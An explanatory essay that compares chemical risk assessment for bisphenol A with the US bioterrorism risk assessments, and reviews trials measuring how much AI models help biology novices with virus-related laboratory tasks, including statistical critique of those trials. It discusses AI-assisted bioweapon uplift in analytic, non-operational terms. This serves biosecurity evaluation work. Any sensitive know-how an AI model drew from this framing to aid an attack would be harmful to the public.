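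Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, set out EFSA's latest calculation. They first converted the mouse dose into a human one. Judging by blood measurements, a person needs only 0.0155 times as much bisphenol A per kilogram as a mouse to have the same exposure in the blood:

0.53 × 0.0155 = 0.0082 µg

They then divided by 2.5 for the remaining differences between mice and people, by 10 for differences among people, and by an extra 2:

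0.0082 ÷ 50 = 0.00016 µg, which they rounded to 0.0002

Almost all of the 20,000-fold cut since 2015 comes from the choice of harm, which lowered the animal dose by a factor of 17,000. The conversion to humans became about four times stricter, while the uncertainty factor fell from 150 to 50, making the limit three times more lenient.

The extra factor of 2 came from expert elicitation. EFSA's panel asked its members how likely it was that some harmful effect relevant to humans began at a dose below 0.0082 µg. Their averaged answers put the probability between 57 and 73 per cent, though members differed considerably. The panel chose a factor large enough to bring that probability down to about 50 per cent. In its 2021 draft, EFSA was about 90 per cent sure that no other effect was more sensitive, and added no such factor. The draft limit was still five times lower than the final one because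 it started from a human dose of 0.00093 µg.

In 2015, EFSA estimated that European adults took in 0.1 to 0.4 µg of bisphenol A per kilogram of body weight a day from food, and it saw no health concern. Those intakes were 500 to 2,000 times the new limit, and EFSA concluded that bisphenol A in food was a health concern for people of every age.

### Are more Th17 cells a harm?

A rise in Th17 cells is an intermediate endpoint, meaning a change that may lead to illness but is not an illness. Regulators call the illness itself an apical endpoint. EFSA accepts an intermediate endpoint if the evidence as a whole indicates that it leads to disease. Its panel noted that Th17 cells play a part in psoriasis, some forms of asthma and other inflammatory conditions.

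The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which deals with bisphenol A because traces can pass from packaging into medicines, applies a stricter test and wants direct evidence that the change causes the disease. In their joint report (EMA, 2023), EMA and EFSA agree that the mice had more Th17 cells but disagree about what that implies. EFSA concedes that there is no direct causal link between Th17 cells and one kind of allergy discussed in its opinion. The agencies concluded that they could not agree, partly because they "rely on different definitions of adversity".

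BfR points out that the mice with more Th17 cells were otherwise healthy. In a large American study, rats received bisphenol A from before birth for up to two years, at doses of up to 25,000 µg per kilogram a day. BfR says the researchers tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harm. EFSA correctly replies that the study did not look at Th17 cells in mice, but the researchers could still have noticed inflammation.

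The true doses in the mouse experiment are uncertain because Luo and colleagues kept the animals in polycarbonate cages, which can release bisphenol A, and fed them ordinary chow that nobody had tested for it. Leist and colleagues, who wrote for the food safety commission of Germany's main research funder, add that the raw data are unavailable and that no one has independently confirmed the result. The claim about confirmation seems too strong, because the UK's Committee on Toxicity reviewed several mouse studies in its *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026) and found clear evidence that bisphenol A increases Th17 cells. But it found no study in which the increase led to inflammation at a concentration relevant to people.

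On the evidence so far, EFSA's critics are more convincing about Th17 cells. But excluding the Th17 findings would not justify the old limit, because Lambré and colleagues found that effects on ovarian follicles, sperm movement and uric acid began at doses at most seven times higher. A critic who defends the old limit must therefore also reject those findings, or the way EFSA converted them to human doses. The EMA does not accept the follicle and sperm movement studies as grounds for concluding that bisphenol A harms fertility. It says that rodents can compensate for slower sperm and that the follicle result came from a single mouse study.

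### The same rats, two conclusions

BfR started instead from sperm counts. In one experiment, rats given 200 µg per kilogram a day for 60 days had lower counts, and BfR calculated a lower bound of 26 µg for the dose that reduces counts by 10 per cent. In another, counts fell at 500 µg but not at 50. In the wider literature, some researchers saw effects on male rodents from about 100 µg, while others who ran comparable studies saw none at 450,000.

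To account for uncertainty, EFSA multiplied fixed factors together, whereas BfR gave each uncertain quantity a range and combined the ranges statistically. According to BfR's *Bisphenol A* (2023), the tolerable intake could lie between 0.14 and 39 µg based on one of the rat experiments, and between 0.20 and 78 µg based on the other. BfR set its limit at about 0.2 µg, the mean of the two lower ends, which it intended to protect 99 per cent of people with 95 per cent confidence. A less cautious agency could have chosen a far higher limit from the same ranges.

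The limits from BfR and EFSA differ by a factor of 1,000. A factor of about 49 comes from the animal doses they started with (26 ÷ 0.53), and the remaining factor of 20 comes from how far below those doses they set their limits (last column of the table above). BfR mainly blames EFSA's conversion from mice to people. EFSA's conversion relied on measurements from only one or two animals in the first hour after a dose, and BfR preferred two 24-hour studies with more animals. BfR's conversion factor for mice ranges from 0.19 to 1.56, which is 12 to 100 times EFSA's 0.0155. This is consistent with BfR's claim that the conversion alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low.

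The FDA was not persuaded by either of the two rat experiments that BfR relied on. In a 2024 review described by the Committee on Toxicity, FDA scientists weighed them against two studies that they judged methodologically strong and that had found no effect on sperm. They kept the no-observed-adverse-effect level of 5,000 µg from older experiments. The FDA compares this dose directly with what people consume instead of dividing it to get a daily limit. The Committee on Toxicity called the review clear and scientifically robust but sided with BfR.

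An adult who takes in 0.4 µg per kilogram of body weight a day, the top of the 2015 range, gets 2,000 times EFSA's limit and twice BfR's, but only 1/12,500 of the dose that the FDA regards as harmless in rodents. BfR declined to say whether consumers were at risk. The intake estimates rest mainly on data from 2008 to 2012, and urine measurements suggest that they were too high even then.

### After 2023

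Other scientists disagree about which agency is right. AgencyIQ's *EFSA’s novel BPA assessment approach defended amid national regulatory dissent* reports that in April 2024 dozens of European and American researchers defended EFSA's cut and criticised BfR and the FDA. Two other authors argued that year that the 2015 limit was still protective.

The EU adopted a ban on bisphenol A in materials that touch food in December 2024. It took effect the following month, with 18 months for industry to comply. As a precaution, the ban also covers other bisphenols, including some known to be hazardous. Officials no longer have to choose between limits of 0.0002 and 0.2, but manufacturers still need something to line cans with. When the Dutch public health institute listed possible substitutes in 2016, it acknowledged that most lacked proper toxicity data.

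In its June 2026 statement, the Committee on Toxicity adopted BfR's limit of 0.2 µg for the UK. Its search for newer evidence found 70 further studies on reproduction, most of them on cells or biological mechanisms. In one experiment, male rats exposed in the womb to 0.4 µg per kilogram a day, well below BfR's starting point, had abnormal testes and fewer mature sperm. The committee wanted more data before relying on this result, because the researchers had mainly been studying a different bisphenol. It called BfR's limit highly, but not excessively, conservative.

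The agencies have at least made their disagreement specific enough to study. Researchers could measure bisphenol A in the blood of more mice over a full day, which would narrow the dispute over the conversion factor. Leist and colleagues suggest repeating the Th17 experiment at higher doses to see whether the animals eventually develop inflammation. They would also like agencies to be able to commission such studies, since most European regulators only assess what others publish or submit. Even with perfect data on the mice, EFSA and the EMA could still disagree about whether to act on a change in cell counts before anyone has seen it cause disease.

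## Bioterrorism before AI: the US government's risk assessments and their reviewers

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a computer model that ranked 28 germs and toxins by how many people terrorists might kill with them. Toxicologists can test a chemical on rats, but nobody can run experiments on terrorism, and biological attacks have been too rare to provide much data. Modellers of AI-assisted attacks now face the same problem.

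A presidential directive of 2004 required a bioterrorism risk assessment every two years. Officials would use it to decide which biological agents to prioritize when funding research, medical countermeasures and preparedness. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio.

### A tree with seventeen stages

Battelle borrowed its method from nuclear engineering. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to one. They draw the steps as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way.

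The 2006 tree began with four kinds of attacker, from international terrorist organisations to lone individuals. It then branched into eight kinds of target and 28 agents. Later stages covered how the attackers obtained, produced and transported the agent, whether the authorities stopped them, and whether anyone noticed the release. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the attacker decided what happened at twelve of the seventeen stages. For each route through the tree, separate models estimated how much of the agent would reach people and how many of them would die.

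For anthrax alone, the tree had more than 35 million routes, though only about 870,000 had a nonzero probability of ending in an attack. A typical route had a probability of about one in ten billion and might result in tens of thousands of deaths, so it added a few millionths of a death to the expected total. The analysts added up the expected deaths across the routes for each agent, then weighted the sum by the chance that terrorists would choose that agent.

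### Where the probabilities came from

Battelle's briefing slides, which DHS (2008) later published, describe several sources. For how often each kind of group would start work on an attack, analysts combined international historical data with advice from intelligence agencies. For targets, they compared the options in pairs. For agents, intelligence experts made a rough ranking, based mainly on "familiarity", and Battelle scored each agent on how deadly, stable and easy to acquire it was. Battelle then combined the two:

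selection probability = (experts' estimate)^0.6 × (Battelle's score)^0.4

Suppose the experts considered one agent ten times as likely as another, and Battelle scored the two equally. The first agent would be rated about four times as likely (10^0.6), or about six times as likely with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2. The choice of exponents is a judgement about whom to trust, and counting past attacks could not settle it.

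The analysts gave each probability a range to represent uncertainty, and a computer drew 500 sets of values from the more than 3,000 ranges. But the National Research Council noted that most of the experts who supplied the estimates worked at Battelle. Three of the 28 agents accounted for about 80 per cent of the probability of selection.

The main result was a chart ranking the agents by risk. DHS divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all agents, so the chart showed each agent's share of the risk but not how many deaths to expect.

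### What the reviewers found

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the Council's committee advised officials not to base decisions on the model until DHS had corrected it.

The committee's main objection was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like the failure of a valve. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, or the government bought a vaccine against it, the analysts' estimate of deaths would change, but their estimate of the chance that a terrorist would choose that agent would not. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have multiplied a low probability that the World Trade Center would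 be the target by a low probability that aircraft would be the weapon, and the result would have looked negligible. The comparison is a little unfair, because reactor engineers also multiply small probabilities, but terrorists, unlike valves, can look for the combination of failures that will kill the most people.

The committee also objected that the assessment gave each agent's share of expected deaths but not the total. It imagined that the United States had developed a detector for biological agents, as cheap as a smoke alarm, that cut expected deaths from every agent to a third. The chart would not change, because each agent's share would stay the same. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly complained that the assessment did not show how bioterrorism compared with other threats. Without a total, the assessment could not be used to set a limit, because a share alone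 cannot be compared with a tolerable number of deaths.

DHS (2008) said in its technical reply that White House staff had asked for relative risks, and that it could restore the total at the "push of a button". A ranking may well be enough to decide which agent to study first, but an official choosing between two vaccines would still need to know how many deaths each was likely to prevent.

Some of the criticism was about plain mistakes, such as the formula for the expected number of successful attacks. Suppose terrorists have carried out one successful attack and keep trying until an attempt fails, and each further attempt has a chance λ of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), which is 10 if λ is 0.9. Battelle's formula gave 1.25, and the correction Battelle sent to the committee gave 91. DHS called the mistake the only real mathematical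 error in the assessment and said that it cancelled out when the analysts divided by the total. It would cancel exactly only if it changed every agent's risk by the same proportion.

The committee also said that the model of how diseases spread was too detailed for the available data, but DHS had the stronger argument here. DHS said the committee had examined a model planned for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 version used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents.

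### Attackers who choose

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed three replacements. The simplest keeps the tree but replaces the probabilities at the attacker's stages with the assumption that the attacker always takes the option that leads to the most expected damage. In the second, the government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government responds with whatever it has bought. The third uses game theory and repeats the calculation with many randomly drawn estimates of damage to see how often each decision turns out best. All three calculate the attacker's behaviour, so experts no longer have to supply it. The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists.

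DHS replied that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals in their estimates. It also argued that the attackers in the committee's models knew too much. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so a terrorist group would hardly know which early choice would eventually kill the most people. A realistic model would need to represent what terrorists believe, and there is even less evidence about that. This is a good reason not to treat the committee's models as forecasts. The committee described its approach as conservative, because it prepares for the worst attack whether or not anyone would think of it.

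DHS also pointed out that the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report, and that a simpler analysis run in parallel had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking. The parallel result is only mildly reassuring, because two methods can agree if they start from similar judgements. At DHS's request, the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt polled seven specialists. Five agreed that event trees were useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to keep event trees but add different methods. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

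### Protecting one target endangers another

A hypothetical example shows how fixed probabilities can go wrong. A terrorist group can attack target A, where the expected toll is 500 deaths, or target B, where it is 400. Experts correctly put the chance that it chooses A at 80 per cent. The government then protects A, which cuts the expected toll there to 100.

| | Before | A protected, choices fixed | A protected, attackers move |
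|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Chance of choosing B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Deaths expected at A, if attacked | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths expected at B, if attacked | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Expected deaths overall | 480 | 160 | 400 |

The defence removed only a sixth of the risk, because the group switched to B. An analyst who kept the original probabilities would report that it had removed two-thirds.

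Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, developed the argument with the risk analyst Tony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They first show how attackers can make a risk estimate wrong by learning of it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attackers find out. If the attackers avoid the top two because the defender will be ready, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, they will choose the third. The top two then have no chance of happening because the experts ranked them as most likely.

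Secrecy does not remove the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attack on one city has a 30 per cent chance of success and an attack on another has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would cut deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut deaths from a successful attack on either to 200,000. The second city seems the obvious one to protect, but suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether an attack there would work, and will attack the first city if it wouldn't.

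- Protecting only the second city saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
- Protecting both lightly saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000.

The obvious choice was the worse one even though the defender's initial probabilities were correct. Brown and Cox acknowledge that protecting only the second city would be right if the attackers could not learn much from their research. The best defence therefore depends on how much the attackers can learn, which the defender may not know.

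Even a long record of attacks may not help. Brown and Cox invent one with more than 2,000 attacks of two types.

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both groups, type B attacks are nearly twice as likely to work as type A attacks. Type A attacks succeed more often overall only because elite attackers have preferred them. A defender who sees only the bottom row will guard against type A. If the new defences pushed all 1,100 type A attackers into type B, and each group's success rate with type B held, about 919 of them would succeed instead of 505.

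Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the least bad worst case across that list. This gives up some protection against the most likely attack to limit the damage if the defender has misjudged the probabilities.

In toxicology, by contrast, the dose-response curve is the same wherever the regulator sets the limit, so the regulator can measure first and decide afterwards. In the two-target example, the estimate was right only until the government acted on it. Dividing by an uncertainty factor would not solve this, because such a factor allows for a fixed gap in knowledge, while an attacker looks for the places where the defender has underestimated the risk.

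People also respond to chemical limits. When the EU banned bisphenol A, manufacturers had to line their cans with something else, which changes what people are exposed to but not how much harm a given dose of bisphenol A does. Part of the bioterrorism model is also ordinary toxicology, since the share of people who fall ill after inhaling a given amount of an agent doesn't depend on anyone's plans. The earlier steps are harder to model because they depend on whether, where and how the attackers decide to attack.

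### The case for estimating anyway

In a note for DHS, Ezell and von Winterfeldt accepted that attackers adapt. They proposed estimating the probabilities under current defences and re-estimating them whenever the defences change. In the two-target example, this would give the right answer if the analyst foresaw the move to B. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot allow for what attackers know and analysts don't. Ezell had also complained that toy examples did not prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample disproves a general claim. That is correct, but one counterexample doesn't show how often real assessments mislead anyone.

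Brown and Cox also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts predict political events and conflicts no better than chance. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites later work by Tetlock and colleagues as a sign that forecasting by judgement has promise even without comparable past cases.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt claim, more modestly, that people can compare risks even when they cannot measure them. It is very hard to say how likely a terrorist group is to use a radioactive "dirty bomb" in the next ten years, but many experts would agree that it is more likely than a nuclear explosion, which is much harder to bring about. Such comparisons support using a model to rank dangers, but a limit on the probability of an attack would require an estimate of the absolute probability, which they concede is very difficult to judge.

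Other defenders recommend "semi-quantitative" assessments, in which analysts present their numbers alongside the evidence and reasoning the numbers leave out. Righetti, summarising this literature, adds that the models should be simple and draw on a representative range of experts. Explicit estimates let others see the assumptions and dispute them one at a time. The political scientists Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions, but a reader can compare their inputs to see why. Most outside experts could not do that with the 2006 assessment, because DHS had classified it as secret.

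## A laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices

Modellers of bioterrorism have to guess what attackers will choose to do. It is easier to measure another step between AI ability and harm, which is whether an AI model helps people with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, an American research nonprofit, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best AI models of the time. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

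### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial whose participants were mostly undergraduates from around Boston. None had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. After everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

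The staff taught participants only laboratory safety. They told participants what to achieve, but left them to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

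A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory, obtain materials and combine the separate steps into one project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps.

### Nine people finished

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
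| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Its width depends mainly on the number of successes in each group, here four and five. As a rough approximation, the interval extends from the ratio in both directions by a factor of

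exp(1.96 × √(1/4 + 1/5)) ≈ 3.7

which gives 0.21 to 2.9, close to the published figures. If just two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. To narrow the factor from 3.7 to 1.5, a trial would need about 45 completions in each group, and at a success rate of 6 per cent that means roughly 750 people per group.

The researchers chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. The forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* were also too optimistic. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore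 decent evidence against a very large effect but almost no evidence against a doubling.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 85 per cent probability that AI helped at all. The pooled estimate makes better use of the data, but the researchers had not planned it in advance, and it describes single tasks rather than the whole sequence.

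The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks, but the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Even there, if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates as large as the one in the table, in the AI group's favour, about 6 per cent of the time. AI probably helped these novices a little, mostly by getting them started.

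### One dose and a control

In toxicological terms, the trial compared one dose with no dose. The dose was access to the AI models of mid-2025, and it changed somewhat during the trial because GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. A toxicologist might call this dose a no-observed-adverse-effect level, but an assessor used to benchmark doses would look at the unfavourable end of the interval, where AI multiplies success by 2.6.

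Even a precise result would have been only one point above zero on a dose-response curve. The trial cannot show whether that point lies on a line that rises steadily with each generation of models or on a flat stretch just before a steep climb.

The AI group had something like a range of doses, because some participants hardly used the models and others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words) with them. Hong and colleagues found that heavier use did not significantly predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). They conclude that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship" between AI access and results.

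The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The estimate is positive, and the interval includes a substantial benefit. More importantly, the participants chose their own doses. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help than someone whose cells are thriving, which could hide a real benefit. Toxicologists avoid this problem by assigning each rat a dose. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of help received, since a long conversation may consist largely of bad advice.

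### How much of the failure was wrong advice?

Some commentators took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills a chatbot cannot teach, while others blamed the models. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute, published a check of these explanations based on the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on DNA assembly, the one task at which the AI group did worse. DNA assembly begins with a choice of materials and method that a person can make entirely at a computer.

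According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones, so difficulty with the hands-on work may not explain all the failures.

| Stage reached in the DNA assembly task | People in the AI group |
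|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So only 29 people could have succeeded at the practical stage, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41 per cent rather than the 21 per cent that the original records implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written questions. The researchers expect a new trial could find more uplift.

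If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choices, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32 per cent instead of 16. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues allow for this by calling 41 per cent an upper figure. The internet group is a further reason for caution, because it had no AI to mislead it and still did about as badly, at 18 per cent. Wrong advice may explain why AI failed to help, but novices evidently make plenty of mistakes without being misled.

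Newer models also still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the moment of a decision and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. But choosing the next experiment in drug discovery is harder than following an established procedure, so the result casts only slight doubt on the expected improvement for novices.

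### The same models on paper

On written problems, novices gained much more from AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for those with only the internet and just over 17 per cent for those with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 times (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) seems to be an odds ratio, as the interval is. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

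Most of these participants used the same generation of models as Active Site's, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer AI cannot explain the difference. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A correct written answer is an intermediate endpoint, like the extra immune cells in the bisphenol A experiments. A regulator who measured the response by written answers would find a steep rise from the same dose that had little visible effect in the laboratory.

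AI working alone often did better than novices using it. In one set of molecular biology problems, the best model scored 49 per cent and the novices with AI scored 25 per cent. This was apparently because many novices didn't know how to use the models well or when to trust them. The same problem could partly explain the weak results at Active Site, where 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. If so, uplift could rise as people get more practice, even if the models stay the same.

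AI made no clear difference on one set of virology problems, for which the researchers had given participants the most relevant scientific paper. The internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53. Zhang and colleagues think the paper already provided much of the help that AI would otherwise have given, although part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests. AI's advantage thus depends on what a novice can already find, so "internet only" is not a fixed zero-dose baseline.

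An earlier small laboratory study had looked more encouraging for AI than Active Site's. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, ten employees with no experience of this kind of work tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck.

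Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers running such studies should mostly give up on statistical significance and record in detail where AI helps and where it doesn't. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. These observations are useful to anyone designing safeguards, but they cannot measure the size of the effect, which is needed for a dose-response curve.

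### The dispute over hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. Romero-Severson and colleagues think the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. If they are right, a model that answers every question correctly might still leave a novice far from success.

Scientists at SecureBio think people exaggerate this barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate routine skills from expert judgement. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and to carry out a whole procedure in weeks or months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills, and point out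 that about 7,500 students, some in high school, take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer organisms.

Active Site's results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices in the DNA task still failed to carry it out. iGEM is weaker evidence than it seems, because its teams usually have teachers and a working laboratory.

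The two sides mainly disagree about what a real attacker would need. Jia and colleagues could be right about how quickly people learn to pipette, but the barrier to an attack would still be high if it required expert judgement. Eight weeks of part-time work is also a short test. A determined group might keep going for a year, and the extra time could either increase the advantage of people with AI or let everyone else catch up.

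### Trained people

There appears to be no public trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. This is a serious gap, because trained people can already do much of the manual work, ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. AI might give them the one thing they lack, or it might equally add very little because they already know more. If AI does help them before it helps novices, trials with novices would give a late warning.

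Studies of written plans don't settle this. Half of the 100 participants in OpenAI's test of GPT-4 had doctorates in biology, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the overall improvement as at most mild and not statistically significant. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, explains in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, why a laboratory trial with experts would be hard to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is hard to define in research nobody has done before, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight. Active Site hopes to extend its method to people such as PhD students.

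### What a series of doses would need

To draw a dose-response curve, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several levels of AI ability, such as the internet alone and four generations of models. All the groups should work at the same time, because people who start in 2027 will be more used to AI than those who started in 2025. Researchers could link trials from different years by including the same old model in each, provided its developer keeps it available.

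Recruiting enough people would be a problem. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in completion of the core tasks, each group would need about 430 people, so five groups would need more than 2,000. Detecting a gap like the one in cell culture (55 to 69 per cent) would take about 185 per group. Researchers could therefore get a curve for a single task with fewer people than for the whole sequence, though the single task is further from the harm.

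They would also need a scale for the dose. Benchmark scores are an obvious candidate, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. If the scale were based on the easier tasks, a 2025 model and a 2026 model could be rated as the same dose but produce very different responses.

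New models come out faster than trials can test them. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session. According to Righetti, the trial took four people more than a year, whereas a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, calls such studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" and concludes that they cannot replace tests of the models themselves.

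Righetti considers cost a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for one leading biology benchmark. Most of the expense is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. He proposes a trial every six months, or one that runs continuously and recruits new participants as models appear, with benchmarks to cover the time between results. He acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

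Developers have meanwhile added more tests of models working alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory that OpenAI used to test its newest model. These tests are quick to repeat, but they again measure the start of the chain. Active Site ran its trial because such scores had not shown whether people benefit.

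The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest trial with human participants, which compared Reflection's model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model. A small number of novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and assessors scored the plans against 14 indicators. Beam gave less help than Kimi K3 by this measure. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the comparison shows only how two doses of AI help differ, which is useful for deciding whether a release adds to the existing risk. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage, and nobody appears to have repeated Active Site's trial with 2026 models and published the results.

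## From laboratory skill to expected deaths: estimates for biological attacks

Trials such as Active Site's show how often novices complete laboratory tasks. To set a limit on risk, an expert body would also need to know how many more people would die if novices succeeded more often. In 2025, Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy nonprofit, published what is probably the most detailed public estimate, before the results of the trial he helped to run were available. He considers an AI system that enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that this would raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

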